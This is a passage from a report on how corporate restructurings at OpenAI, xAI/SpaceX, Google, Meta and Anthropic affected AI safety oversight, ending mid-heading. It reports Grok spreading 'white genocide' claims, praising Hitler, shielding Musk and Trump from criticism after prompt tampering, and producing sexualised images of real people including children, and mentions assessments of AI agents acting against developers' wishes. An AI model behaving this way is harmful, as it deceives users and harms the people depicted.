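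The Foundation also holds a warrant, which gives it a right to more shares if the company's share price rises more than tenfold over 15 years. The Foundation's $130 billion stake implies that the company is worth $500 billion, so if the number of shares stayed the same, the company would have to be worth more than $5 trillion for the warrant to pay out. Not For Private Gain raises the concern that this rewards the Foundation for favouring speed when caution would serve the public better, and could bias release decisions.

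The campaigners called the outcome a substantial improvement on the December 2024 plan. But it gives the nonprofit less control than the structure it replaced. Until 2025 the nonprofit managed the entire business, and now it chooses the directors and has approval rights over safety and security. OpenAI's *Built to benefit everyone* defends the result as the strongest form of "mission-focused governance in the industry today".

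### The safety conditions

The two states obtained nearly the same terms. Not For Private Gain cites matching paragraphs in Delaware's formal statement and California's memorandum for each of the safety conditions below. Delaware's public summary, however, lists "advance notice" of significant governance changes without giving a number of days, and leaves out the regular meetings.

| Condition | State | What triggers it | Who can check it |
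|---|---|---|---|
| Directors consider only the mission | Both | A board or committee decision on safety or security | Mostly the directors themselves |
| The nonprofit's safety committee can halt a release | Both | The committee's own judgement | The committee, and the states if they ask |
| At least two nonprofit directors stay off the company's board | Both | One year after the recapitalisation | Anyone who reads the list of directors |
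| Regular meetings with the attorney general | Both | Every quarter for company executives, twice a year for nonprofit directors | The attorneys general |
| 21 days' notice | Both | Specified changes to control, mission or the nonprofit's rights | The attorneys general |
| Headquarters stay in California | California | A plan to move | California |

The most unusual condition is the rule on the mission. Unlike directors of other public benefit corporations, OpenAI's directors may not consider shareholders' returns at all when they decide on safety and security. For example, they may not count a billion-dollar loss as a reason to vote against a delay that would make a dangerous release less likely.

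The rule is hard to check, because a director who wants to protect revenue can usually find another reason for approving a release. Not For Private Gain therefore asks the attorneys general to require written records, made at the time, of how the safety committee reached its important decisions. The rule also depends on someone recognising that a decision is about safety. The memorandum covers everything the committee's members do in that role, but a budget or a launch date may reach the company's board as a purely commercial item. Lobbying is not expressly covered either, as the campaigners complain.

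A related term requires the company to publish the OpenAI Charter, which describes the principles it will follow in pursuing its mission. In the Charter, OpenAI promises to stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that comes close to building artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. But according to Not For Private Gain, this promise does not legally bind the company, because it is missing from the certificate of incorporation.

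### The Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board set up the Safety and Security Committee in May 2024, within weeks of the end of the Superalignment team, to make recommendations to the full board. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Forms Safety Committee as It Trains New Frontier Model* listed Altman among the committee's leaders. The committee became more independent after a 90-day review. According to The Decoder, Zico Kolter, a machine learning professor at Carnegie Mellon University, became chair, three other directors served with him, and Altman was no longer a member. The committee could now delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns.

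The 2025 conditions keep this committee within the nonprofit and specify that it can require extra safeguards or halt a release even when a model falls below the risk thresholds that would otherwise block it, so it can act on a danger that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework does not measure. In an interview carried by Fortune (2025), Kolter said the committee's remit covers the whole range of safety and security issues, not only existential ones. California's memorandum also requires a contract between the Foundation and the company that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the company's safety actions. California receives a copy of the contract.

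A board resolution of 15 September 2024 sets the exact limits of the power. The resolution is not public, though Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to publish it. The committee also depends on the information it receives. Its chair may attend every meeting of the company's board and receives the information the company's directors regularly get, plus anything else they receive on AI safety. This access would not have helped with the warning of May 2026, which had not reached even the leaders handling the July incident.

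The committee's limited capacity is another weakness, since a few part-time directors cannot examine every model in detail. The memorandum does not require the Foundation to staff and resource the committee properly, although the *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review published a year after the deal, claims that it does. Under the memorandum, the Foundation may use the company's employees, research and models, free of charge, when it reasonably needs them for its mission. If the Foundation and the company disagree about what is reasonable, the Foundation's board decides. The committee could probably get its own evaluators this way, but nobody has to provide them unless the Foundation asks.

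It is unclear whether the committee has ever halted a release. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, described the pauses of August 2026 as the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, but management could have ordered them under the Preparedness Framework without the committee. In September, Sizov (2026) wrote in a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report that the committee had the final say on releases such as Astra, released the week before. If so, the committee allowed Astra, the first model with a Critical rating, to launch. Kolter had not commented publicly on that summer's incidents, and OpenAI did not answer TechCrunch's question about his view of the company's approach to safety.

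A veto can work even if the committee never uses it, as long as managers fix problems because they expect the committee to object. The veto would also go unused if the committee approved everything it received. Outsiders could more easily tell which was happening if the committee published the reasons for its decisions.

### Two boards with mostly the same members

In October 2025 the Foundation had eight directors, and all but Kolter also sat on the company's board. OpenAI said the overlap would "avoid fragmented governance". Both states gave the Foundation a year to have at least two directors who served only the nonprofit.

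OpenAI met that deadline seven weeks early. On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation appointed Paul Christiano to its board and to the safety committee, with only a non-voting observer's seat on the company's board. California's memorandum calls for "at least one current NFP [nonprofit] director" besides the committee's chair to serve only on the nonprofit's board, and in *Our structure* OpenAI had likewise described an existing director making that change. It recruited a newcomer instead, so no one gave up a seat on the company's board. Delaware's summary refers simply to two directors, and even the *OpenAI Report Card* accepts that the appointment met the requirement.

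Christiano is the kind of director the campaigners had asked for. He led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021 and has since evaluated frontier models for the US government, where he will now step back from all model evaluations and anything involving OpenAI. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026), he put the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three. He did not think the industry, including OpenAI, was on track to make that risk acceptable. He also asked the world to judge developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but the committee has not published its decisions, so outsiders cannot yet judge them this way.

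However, the condition sets a number of nonprofit-only directors rather than a proportion. In July 2026, OpenAI added two finance executives, David Vélez and Robin Vince, to both boards. The Foundation therefore has eleven directors, nine of whom also have duties to the company's investors. The share of nonprofit-only directors rose only from one in eight to two in eleven.

Not For Private Gain argues that the Foundation's power to hire and fire directors means little if most of the people using it are loyal to the company. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that nonprofit control "is illusory" because the nonprofit had never imposed its values on the business. The nonprofit's board did try in November 2023, when it dismissed Altman, but it failed within five days. To address divided loyalties, the attorneys general required directors who sit on both boards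 to take annual training on their separate duties from the company's chief compliance officer and outside lawyers.

More evidence about directors' interests came from a lawsuit over OpenAI's departure from its nonprofit purpose, brought by Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder who now heads a rival developer. The *OpenAI Report Card*, which draws on documents disclosed in the case, reports that Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman and the director Adam D'Angelo held personal stakes in Cerebras, a chip maker that signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the memorandum.

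D'Angelo's reported stake is the most directly relevant to safety oversight, because he joined the safety committee at its creation and stayed on when Kolter became chair. A director who owns part of a supplier may gain when OpenAI expands quickly, and the mission-only rule forbids him to consider that gain when he votes on safety. The documents do not show that he or anyone else approved an unsafe model for money, but they raise doubts about another condition, that most of the company's directors must be independent, because the company's own board decides who qualifies as independent.

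### Notice, meetings and enforcement

California's memorandum requires the Foundation to give 21 days' written notice before consenting to a change of control over the company, a change to the mission in the company's charter, an amendment that removes the Foundation's sole right to appoint directors or materially reduces its other Class N rights, or a move of either headquarters out of California. The attorney general can hire experts to review the proposal and recover reasonable costs from the Foundation.

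The notice gives the state time to go to court, but not an automatic veto. A share listing would not by itself require notice if the Foundation kept control and its Class N rights. In the memorandum, OpenAI also promises advance notice of any material change to the safety committee's authority, but with no set period.

If OpenAI breaks a term, California can take the company to San Francisco Superior Court. Neither side can end the agreement alone. The memorandum sets no fines and does not require OpenAI to hold back a model during a dispute, so the state would have to seek a court order. Obsolete's *The End of OpenAI's Nonprofit Era* reported that both attorneys general had made their decision not to object depend on the conditions and reserved the right to go to court. Jennings said her office was "not shy" about doing so, and Bonta promised to keep "a close eye" on the company.

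A missed board deadline would be easy to prove, but a breach of the mission-only rule would be much harder, and the evidence might emerge only after the model had been in use for months. The regular meetings could reveal problems sooner, but the attorneys general would need to know what to ask. Even so, Not For Private Gain says the states may supervise OpenAI more closely in practice than before, because the agreement requires the company to report to them and they no longer have to start each inquiry from scratch.

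### The terms and the 2026 reorganisations

None of the four events that require notice involves safety staff. OpenAI could therefore close Mission Alignment, put its safety teams under a research leader and divide up the work of Preparedness without warning either state. It would, however, have to give three weeks' notice before moving its headquarters to Nevada. The memorandum has no staffing baseline (a record of the posts and skills that safety work needs) and does not require OpenAI to assess how a reorganisation might affect safety.

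The safety committee oversees the company's "safety and security processes and practices" in developing and deploying models, which could include a new reporting line for safety staff. Whether the July change needed the committee's approval depends partly on the unpublished resolution. The committee may have approved the change, raised no objection, or never been asked to decide on it.

State officials can also ask about reorganisations at their quarterly meetings with executives, since OpenAI must provide timely information about its operations. They have other powers too, and according to the *OpenAI Report Card*, California's attorney general announced an investigation into the Hugging Face incident in September 2026. That failure was already public, but if a reorganisation quietly leaves no one responsible for a test, the state may have nothing to investigate until something goes wrong.

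## Mergers and acquisitions at X, xAI and SpaceX

Elon Musk bought Twitter in October 2022 and later renamed it X. His AI developer, xAI, took over X on 28 March 2025, and his rocket company, SpaceX, took over xAI on 2 February 2026. SpaceX listed its shares that June. SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed before the listing, describes the 2025 and 2026 deals as transactions between companies under common control, because Musk controlled both sides. Only the Twitter purchase put a new person in charge, and it also produced the clearest evidence of cuts to safety staff.

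### The Twitter cuts

According to *Report reveals the extent of deep cuts to safety staff*, from Australia's online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, X had cut its trust and safety staff worldwide by a third since the acquisition. Some jobs were cut much more deeply. The number of safety engineers fell by 80%, public policy staff by almost 80%, and the moderators X employed directly by more than half. These figures come from X itself, which the regulator required to report its staffing.

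Musk was cutting almost everything at the time. He told the BBC in April 2023 that the company's workforce had fallen by roughly 80%, from just under 8,000 to about 1,500. Safety engineers therefore left at about the same rate as employees overall, and trust and safety staff as a whole left at a lower rate. That makes it harder to argue that Musk singled out safety, but X still had hundreds of millions of users, so the amount of abuse to find and remove did not shrink with the workforce.

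Twitter also dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022. The team had audited the platform's algorithms and published unflattering results, including a 2021 study that found Twitter's photo-cropping tool favoured white faces.

Musk defended the layoffs by saying that Twitter was losing more than $4 million a day. But the purchase had added about $13 billion to the company's debt, so the deal caused part of the financial pressure.

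### Grok before and after the X merger

X users can call xAI's chatbot, Grok, into a public conversation by tagging it. The table lists Grok's main failures alongside the changes of ownership.

| Date | Ownership | Safety staff and framework | Grok's failures and the response |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | | xAI publishes a draft safety framework | Users find an instruction protecting Musk and Donald Trump from criticism |
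| 28 March 2025 | xAI acquires X | | |
| May 2025 | | xAI misses its deadline for the final framework | Grok brings up "white genocide" in unrelated answers |
| July 2025 | | Grok 4 launches without a safety report | Grok praises Adolf Hitler |
| August–September 2025 | | xAI publishes its framework, then dismisses an engineer who says he raised safety concerns | |
| December 2025–January 2026 | | Three safety leads leave; xAI issues a new framework | Grok makes sexualised images of real people; two countries block it |
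| 2 February 2026 | SpaceX acquires xAI | Head of research and safety leaves eight days later | Irish regulator opens an inquiry that month |
| June 2026 | SpaceX lists its shares | xAI revises its framework | Lawsuits and investigations continue |

In February 2025, a month before the merger, someone changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, so that it would ignore sources accusing Musk or Trump of spreading misinformation. Fortune (2025) reported that xAI's chief engineer, Igor Babuschkin, blamed an employee who had come from OpenAI. He said xAI had reversed the change once users pointed it out, which he took as proof that publishing the prompts worked. The incident also showed that an employee could alter a public product without anyone at the company noticing before users did.

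In May, seven weeks after the merger, Grok began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into answers on other subjects. xAI blamed another unauthorised change to the prompt and promised to stop employees from changing it without review. The February change had already exposed this weakness, so the merger cannot have created it and at most distracted the people who should have fixed it.

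### A late and weak safety framework

In May 2024 xAI and 15 other companies promised to publish safety frameworks under the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). xAI issued a draft in February 2025 and set a deadline of 10 May 2025 for the final version. Çelebi (2025) reported in *xAI misses its own AI safety deadline so what now* that the company missed this deadline, citing the watchdog group The Midas Project. The document that xAI (2025) eventually published is dated 20 August, more than three months late. The X merger closed six weeks before the deadline and may have contributed to the delay, but there is no public evidence that it did.

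xAI released Grok 4 in July, before it had a final framework. Fortune (2025) pointed out that xAI had also promised in Seoul to be open about its models' capabilities and risk assessments. xAI published its first model card, the counterpart of OpenAI's system cards, at about the same time as the framework. For about six weeks, people were using xAI's most capable model without the safety information the company had promised. This lapse fell between the two mergers.

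The framework's main test for loss of control was lenient. It allowed xAI to deploy a model if it gave dishonest answers less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* criticised this test and argued that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe.

xAI replaced the framework on 31 December 2025, the day before a California law requiring large developers to publish one took effect. In the new version, xAI (2025) sorted dangerous model behaviour into three groups: openness to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deceiving users, and abilities that also have harmful uses, such as hacking. The version that xAI (2026) issued on 30 June, after the SpaceX deal, keeps the same three groups. The acquisition therefore did not sweep away this part of the written policy, whatever happened to the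 staff who had to carry it out.

### Three people in two hundred

The only specific figure for xAI's model safety staff comes from Devin Kim, a former engineer. He told New York City Council in October 2026 that three of the company's 200 technical employees (1.5%) had worked on safety training in his time there, according to BKReader's *NYC Council Holds Follow-Up AI Safety Hearing on SpaceXAI*. (SpaceXAI is the AI business's current name.) The count covers only training Grok to behave safely, so it may leave out people who tested models or moderated content on X.

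Kim joined xAI in 2024 and lost his job in September 2025, five months before SpaceX bought the company. In a lawsuit filed in June 2026, he alleges that xAI fired him for raising safety concerns, shortly before he was due to present them to its leaders (Bloomberg, *Former xAI Staffer Says He Was Fired for Questioning Grok Safety*, 2026). *xAI Safety* (Kang, 2026) reports Kim's claim that co-founder Jimmy Ba rejected his demands for safety measures and fired him. Kim also testified that his boss had called safety work useless because AI "will kill us all anyway".

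Kim is suing the company and now heads an AI safety organisation, so he has an interest in the outcome. But he made the claims under his own name and gave details that a court can check. At the hearing, SpaceXAI's witness, Gabriela Castillo Madrid, said she knew nothing about his dismissal. She works in government affairs, so her answer neither confirms nor refutes his account.

If Kim's figure is roughly right, xAI had little safety work for the SpaceX deal to damage. A regulator comparing staff numbers before and after the deal might find only a small fall and conclude that the acquisition had gone well. The same comparison showed a large loss at Twitter because the company had built up a large safety staff before its acquisition.

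### The sexualised images of winter 2025 to 2026

Grok's most harmful failure began in late December 2025 and became a public scandal in January. Users on X asked it to edit photographs of real people, including children, to make them appear undressed, and Grok posted the results in public replies. Intelligibberish's *When AI Safety Teams Quit*, an article on a little-known website, gives a rate of 6,700 sexualised images an hour, which is best treated as a rough estimate.

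Governments reacted within days. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened a formal investigation into X on 12 January. xAI restricted the editing of pictures of real people in mid-January. The European Commission opened proceedings before the end of the month, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission opened an inquiry in February into how Grok had used Europeans' personal data, including children's.

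SpaceX completed its purchase of xAI on 2 February, after the image tool failed, so the acquisition did not cause the failure. Even if the companies were already negotiating in December, no public evidence connects the talks to the image tool.

However, Intelligibberish names three safety staff who announced their departures in the weeks before the scandal: Vincent Stark, head of product safety; Norman Mu, who led safety for post-training and reasoning; and Alex Chen, who led work on Grok's personality and behaviour. None gave a reason. On a team as small as the one Kim described, losing three leads could leave several tasks without an owner. xAI has not said who was supposed to test the image tool before release, so it is unclear whether this happened.

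Of the three ownership changes, the purchase of Twitter has the most plausible link to the scandal. The images spread through X, which had made heavy cuts to the safety engineers who would normally build tools to detect them and the moderators who would take them down. But the staffing figures cover only the first months after the purchase, and X may have hired again before 2026. Musk's preference for a less restricted chatbot could also explain the failure on its own.

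### The departures after the SpaceX deal

Two co-founders announced that they were leaving in the week after the purchase closed. Tony Wu, who led the reasoning team, left on 9 February, and Ba left the next day. Fortune (2026) reported that six of xAI's twelve founders had left and that Ba had led both research and safety.

Four of those six left before SpaceX owned the company, though departures may have sped up after the deal. Kyle Kosic moved to OpenAI in mid-2024 and Christian Szegedy left in February 2025, both before the X merger. Babuschkin left in August 2025 to start an investment firm, and Greg Yang left in January 2026 because of his health.

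Ba's exit is also hard to count as a loss for safety. Ba was xAI's head of safety and left eight days after an acquisition, but Kim alleges that Ba had blocked safety work.

On 11 February Musk told staff that he was reorganising xAI into four areas: Grok's chat and voice products, coding, the Imagine video tool, and Macrohard, a project to run a software company with AI agents. "What matters is velocity and acceleration," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Musk Restructures xAI’s Teams After Co-Founders Depart* (2026). He later wrote that xAI "had to part with some people" to work faster, so some of the departures were probably dismissals. None of the four areas is dedicated to safety, but safety staff could work in any of them.

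One of the former employees who spoke to The Verge for *What's behind the mass exodus at xAI?* called safety "a dead org at xAI" and said the company had let its safety team go, leaving little review of changes before they reached users. The Decoder's *xAI's founder exodus reportedly tied to safety concerns* reported a claim that Musk saw safety measures as censorship and had pushed to make Grok less restricted.

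The safety claims rest on about two anonymous sources who spoke to The Verge. The evidence looks broader than it is because several outlets repeated their remarks. Ha (2026) noted in *Is safety is ‘dead’ at xAI?* that at least one of them had left before the February wave, so that person could describe how xAI treated safety earlier but had not seen the reorganisation from inside. Their account fits Kim's and mostly describes a weakness that predates the SpaceX deal.

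Musk replied that "everyone's job is safety", according to MEXC, a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. He argued that neither Tesla nor SpaceX has a large separate safety department. But SpaceX needs a licence from the Federal Aviation Administration to launch, and after several failed Starship flights the agency did not let it fly again until it was satisfied that the problem did not threaten the public. No US agency can suspend Grok in this way, so if no one at xAI is specifically responsible for safety and a test is missed, there is no outside inspector to notice.

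xAI kept changing after February. Guodong Zhang, the co-founder who oversaw image generation, left in March, and Musk wrote that xAI "was not built right first time around" and that he was rebuilding it (Bloomberg's *Musk Pledges to Rebuild xAI as Another Co-Founder Departs* (2026)). In June an engineer from SpaceX's satellite internet business took charge of the hundreds of specialists who help train Grok, as Bloomberg's *Musk’s xAI Taps Starlink Staffer to Run Grok Training Team* (2026) reported. His appointment is a clear effect of the acquisition, though not necessarily a bad one for safety.

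By the autumn, SpaceXAI was again referring to a safety team. *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades* (Deutscher, 2026) reported the launch of a new model in September. Less than four weeks later, the council's speaker, Julie Menin, told the New York hearing that she had used Grok to make a sexualised image of herself within seconds. Castillo Madrid replied that the safety team "could look into that specific instance", according to The Riverdale Press' *‘Unable to produce answers to basic questions’* (2026). The safeguards were therefore still failing a simple test nine months after the scandal.

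### What a listed parent has to disclose

xAI was a private company during most of these events, and outsiders learned about it mainly from leaks, lawsuits and Musk's posts. SpaceX's listing added a more reliable source, because a company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face legal claims from them. Fortune (2026) put the proceeds of the share sale at about $75 billion.

SpaceX acknowledged in the prospectus that Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes carry "heightened risks", including non-consensual imagery. It confirmed that authorities in the United States and abroad were investigating whether people had used its AI products to make sexualised images of children, and that it had already lost access to some markets. Zeff and Dave (2026) reported in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing* that SpaceX had set aside $530 million for possible legal losses as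 of December 2025, partly because of complaints about Grok's images.

MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *SpaceX Warns Probes Into xAI Could Limit Market Access* explains that companies list such risks partly to protect themselves from later lawsuits, and that a listed risk is not a forecast. Securities law focuses on what could affect the value of the shares, and does not specifically require a developer to report how many people test its models or which tests they skipped. A company could therefore warn investors what a scandal may cost without reporting that its number of safety trainers had fallen from three to one.

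Being part of a much larger company also changes the financial incentives. The $530 million would be a serious loss for most start-ups, but it is about 0.7% of what SpaceX raised in its listing. But SpaceX sells satellite internet in 167 countries and has far more to lose if a government punishes the whole group for Grok's behaviour. That threat would give its managers a much stronger reason to fix Grok. When an early version of the filing became public in April, The Star's *Exclusive-SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026) could not establish whether regulators might shut out all of SpaceX or only xAI.

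SpaceX's other shareholders have little power to make demands of the company, because Musk holds shares with ten votes each and can choose a majority of the board. This makes SpaceX a "controlled company" under Nasdaq's rules, which exempt such companies from some governance requirements. SpaceX told investors that it intended to use these exemptions.

The courts may reveal more than the company's filings. MadRobot's *New Mexico sues Elon Musk himself* (1 December 2026) reported that the state had sued Musk, xAI, X and SpaceX, alleging that Grok had made sexual images of real children in New Mexico and that the defendants had ignored warnings from staff. If the case goes ahead, the state can demand internal documents showing who gave those warnings, when, and who decided not to act on them.

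## Google, Meta and Anthropic: internal reorganisations and a share listing

Google, Meta and Anthropic have all restructured without a new owner taking control. Google and Meta reorganised their AI teams while their founders kept most of the shareholder votes, and Anthropic's founders secured a majority of the general vote when the company sold shares to the public. Their records help separate the effects of reorganising from those of a takeover such as Musk's purchase of Twitter. Google mostly moved its safety work within the company, while Meta's safety work lost human reviewers. Outside checks on Anthropic grew, but the company also loosened some of its promises.

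### Google's merger and its responsibility teams

In April 2023, five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT, Google merged its two leading AI research groups: DeepMind, a London company it had bought in 2014, and Google Brain, which it had built in-house. It put DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis in charge. Hassabis (2023) told staff that a new Scientific Board, led by Koray Kavukcuoglu, would oversee the progress and direction of research. He expected them to have many questions about what the merger meant for their teams.

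Such uncertainty can leave nobody responsible for a task, but no public evidence shows that Google dropped a safety test because of the merger. When the combined lab released its first Gemini model that December, Google published a technical report that covered safety testing.

Google's responsible-AI teams moved several times afterwards. In January 2024 WIRED reported that Google had split up the group that checked projects against the company's AI principles, after the group's leader left. Three months later Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved the responsible-AI teams in Google Research into DeepMind, to put them closer to the people building the models. Other responsibility teams went to the central trust and safety group, where he promised to invest more in testing.

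Google's 2026 plan to move about 90 people from DeepMind to global affairs is the opposite of its 2024 move. The two moves may not involve the same people, but Google has changed its mind about where responsibility staff should work. If working close to the model builders helped in 2024, Google needs to explain how the 90 will keep early access to new models from outside the lab.

### The late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro

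Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 without a model card. It told TechCrunch that it had tested the model but had not yet published a card because the release was experimental. In mid-April, Google published a short card, which critics said contained little about dangerous capabilities. It published a fuller version on 28 April, nearly five weeks after people had started using the model.

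Like xAI, Google had signed the Seoul commitments of 2024. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused the company in an open letter of breaking them. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The two sides disagree about whether a model counts as released when the public can use it but its developer calls it experimental. The critics have the stronger argument, because the label did not change what users could do with the model. The lapse was in reporting, however, and no public evidence contradicts Google's account that it tested the model first.

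The race to release models seems a better explanation for the delay than the merger, which was nearly two years old by then. OpenAI's report on deep research was also late that quarter, and xAI launched Grok 4 without a report in July. The three companies had different recent histories, but within six months all of them had published reports late or not at all. Google's reporting had improved by November 2025, when it published both a model card and a separate report on severe risks for Gemini 3 Pro in the month the model launched.

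### A new head of Google DeepMind

Hassabis handed DeepMind over to Kavukcuoglu in stages. In June 2025, Pichai made Kavukcuoglu chief AI architect, reporting directly to Pichai, according to Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025). Kavukcuoglu remained DeepMind's chief technology officer and still reported to Hassabis in that role. On 5 August 2026, he took over the lab in what Nolan (2026) described in Fortune as a major restructuring. Hassabis became DeepMind's chair and the chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company.

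Pichai and Hassabis explained the change to staff in messages that Google published as *The next chapter of our AI momentum*. Kavukcuoglu would run Gemini development, frontier research, and the teams behind the Gemini app and developer tools. Jeff Dean, a senior scientist who had been at Google for 27 years, was leaving to start a public benefit corporation with his colleague Sanjay Ghemawat. Hassabis wrote that Kavukcuoglu and his deputies had been in charge of the models "for a while". The new head therefore already knew the work, which should have limited the loss of knowledge.

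Neither man mentioned safety teams or release review. An omission from a staff message is weak evidence of neglect, but the possibility matters because Kavukcuoglu is now responsible for the research, the models and the app that sells them. He may therefore have to settle disputes between evaluators and product managers. He reports to Pichai, who told staff that the company had to "move fast and with clear purpose".

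Google was also under high commercial pressure. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) described the change as part of a series of departures at a company struggling to keep pace with OpenAI and Anthropic. Peter Liu, a former Google employee quoted in Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), predicted that more talent would leave. Google did not attribute the change to delays in releasing models.

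METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* provides a starting point for measuring the effect of Google's reorganisation. It describes a pilot assessment of the risk that AI agents used inside AI companies might act against their developers' wishes. Google, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI took part between 16 February and 16 March 2026. If METR repeated the exercise at Google, it could compare the lab's controls before and after Kavukcuoglu took over. The public record so far supports the claim that Google's safety work moved, but lacks the staff numbers needed to tell whether it also shrank.

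### Meta's Responsible AI team and Superintelligence Labs

Meta broke up its Responsible AI team in November 2023. The team, which dated from 2019, had looked for problems such as unfair treatment of some groups of users. Most of its members joined the group building generative AI products, and others went to AI infrastructure. Meta said they would continue to support responsible AI across the company. Business Insider had reported earlier that year that layoffs had greatly weakened the team, and that it had little autonomy and needed long negotiations to get its proposals carried out. Some members may therefore have had more influence after moving to a product group.

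Meta began a much larger reorganisation in June 2025, when it moved its AI work into Meta Superintelligence Labs. The new organisation was led by Alexandr Wang, the founder of Scale AI, a data company in which Meta had just bought a 49% stake. Meta was reorganising because it had fallen behind. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers that spring. In August it divided the new organisation into four groups, and in October it cut about 600 jobs from the research, product and infrastructure groups, but none from TBD Lab, the small group building its most advanced models.

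Wang told staff that with a smaller team "fewer conversations will be required to make a decision", and that each person would be more "load-bearing". This may well speed up research, but it is a concern for release reviews, because people raise objections in some of those conversations, and staff with more work have less time to investigate an unexpected test result. Meta did not say how many of the 600 worked on safety, so the total does not show how many safety staff were lost.

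### Meta's automated risk review

The change to product reviews bears more directly on safety. For years, Meta's risk reviewers had examined new features before launch for threats to privacy, harm to children and the spread of false or violent content. In May 2025 NPR reported, citing internal documents, that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of these assessments. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually receive an immediate decision, with conditions to meet before launch. Meta was considering automating reviews even in sensitive areas such as AI safety and risks to young people.

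Meta defended the plan as a way to simplify decisions. It said it was automating only low-risk decisions, that people would still handle new and complex problems, and that it audited the automated decisions. Reviewers do spend much of their time on changes that are unlikely to hurt anyone, and automating those reviews would give them more time for dangerous changes.

Whether this works depends on how well the system sorts the cases. If, hypothetically, Meta automated the review of 900 out of 1,000 changes and the system wrongly treated 2% of those 900 as harmless, 18 risky changes would reach users without human review. The system's decision also relies on answers from the product team, which wants to launch. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told NPR that product managers and engineers are not privacy experts and that the company judges them mainly on how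 quickly they launch products.

In October 2025, at about the time of the cuts in Superintelligence Labs, Meta also laid off staff in its risk organisation, more than 100 according to The New York Times. The link between a reorganisation and a smaller safety function is unusually clear in this case because Michel Protti, Meta's executive in charge of product compliance and privacy, told employees that automated controls had reduced the need for some of their jobs.

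Reviews did not necessarily get worse with a smaller team, and the human process also had serious failures. In August 2025 Reuters revealed internal rules that had allowed Meta's chatbots to hold romantic conversations with children. Meta's legal, policy and engineering staff had approved the rules, as had its chief ethicist, and the company removed the passages after Reuters asked about them. Meta has not published a fair comparison of the two processes, in which the automated system and experienced reviewers would assess the same past projects to see how many known problems each missed.

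A settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission that took effect in 2020 requires Meta to review the privacy risks of every new or changed product before launch and document the result. It does not require similar reviews for the wider dangers of AI models, so Meta has more freedom to scale those back.

### Anthropic's share listing

Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic confidentially files its S-1 first*, reported that Anthropic, then valued at $965 billion, gave regulators a confidential draft S-1 on 1 June 2026. The public version followed on 26 October, and trading began on 19 November, less than six months after the first filing.

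The filing, Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), describes a company with five classes of stock, which divide money and votes in different ways.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, the founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
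| F (one share) | A company owned by the seven founders | 50.1% of the general vote | No |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |
| T (one share) | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | No |

The Class F share lets the founders win any general vote even if every other shareholder opposes them, but the trust chooses most of the board. On a seven-seat board, for example, the trust would fill four seats and the founders' share would decide the other three. Anthropic intends the trustees to be independent and have no financial interest in the company.

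Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* that if most of the founders cannot agree on a vote, their votes are divided in the same proportions as those of Class A holders. The founders lose their share of the vote once the holding company has had fewer than three of them for 90 days, while the trust's share has no expiry date. The founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would not reduce their voting power.

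This structure protects safety work by preventing public shareholders from voting out the directors when a safety test delays a product. Shareholders can still sell their shares, and a falling price hurts employees who own stock and makes it more expensive to raise money. The structure also gives outsiders little power to correct founders who become careless.

Opinions differ on how strong a check the trust provides. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026), reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He also thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but not an AI safety body. Lichtenberg's list of trustees partly supports that view. The chair, Neil Buddy Shah, runs a global health organisation, and Richard Fontaine runs a national security think tank. Ben Bernanke formerly led the Federal Reserve, and Christopher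 Stubbs is a Harvard physicist who advises the US government on national security. The fifth seat was empty in late October.

Bernanke joined in June and Stubbs in October, so half the sitting trustees arrived while Anthropic was preparing to list. New trustees may ask questions about the company's risk reports that their predecessors had stopped asking, but they have to learn a technical subject at a busy time.

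Anthropic's directors may legally weigh shareholders' returns when they decide on safety, but the attorneys general's conditions forbid OpenAI's directors to do so. Anthropic was never a nonprofit, so its listing gave those officials no similar chance to impose conditions. Mowshowitz adds that Anthropic's business plan depends on using AI to speed up AI development, and that the company warns it will lose to rivals if this fails. Investors have therefore backed a plan that would suffer if Anthropic alone slowed down.

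### Changes to Anthropic's safety framework

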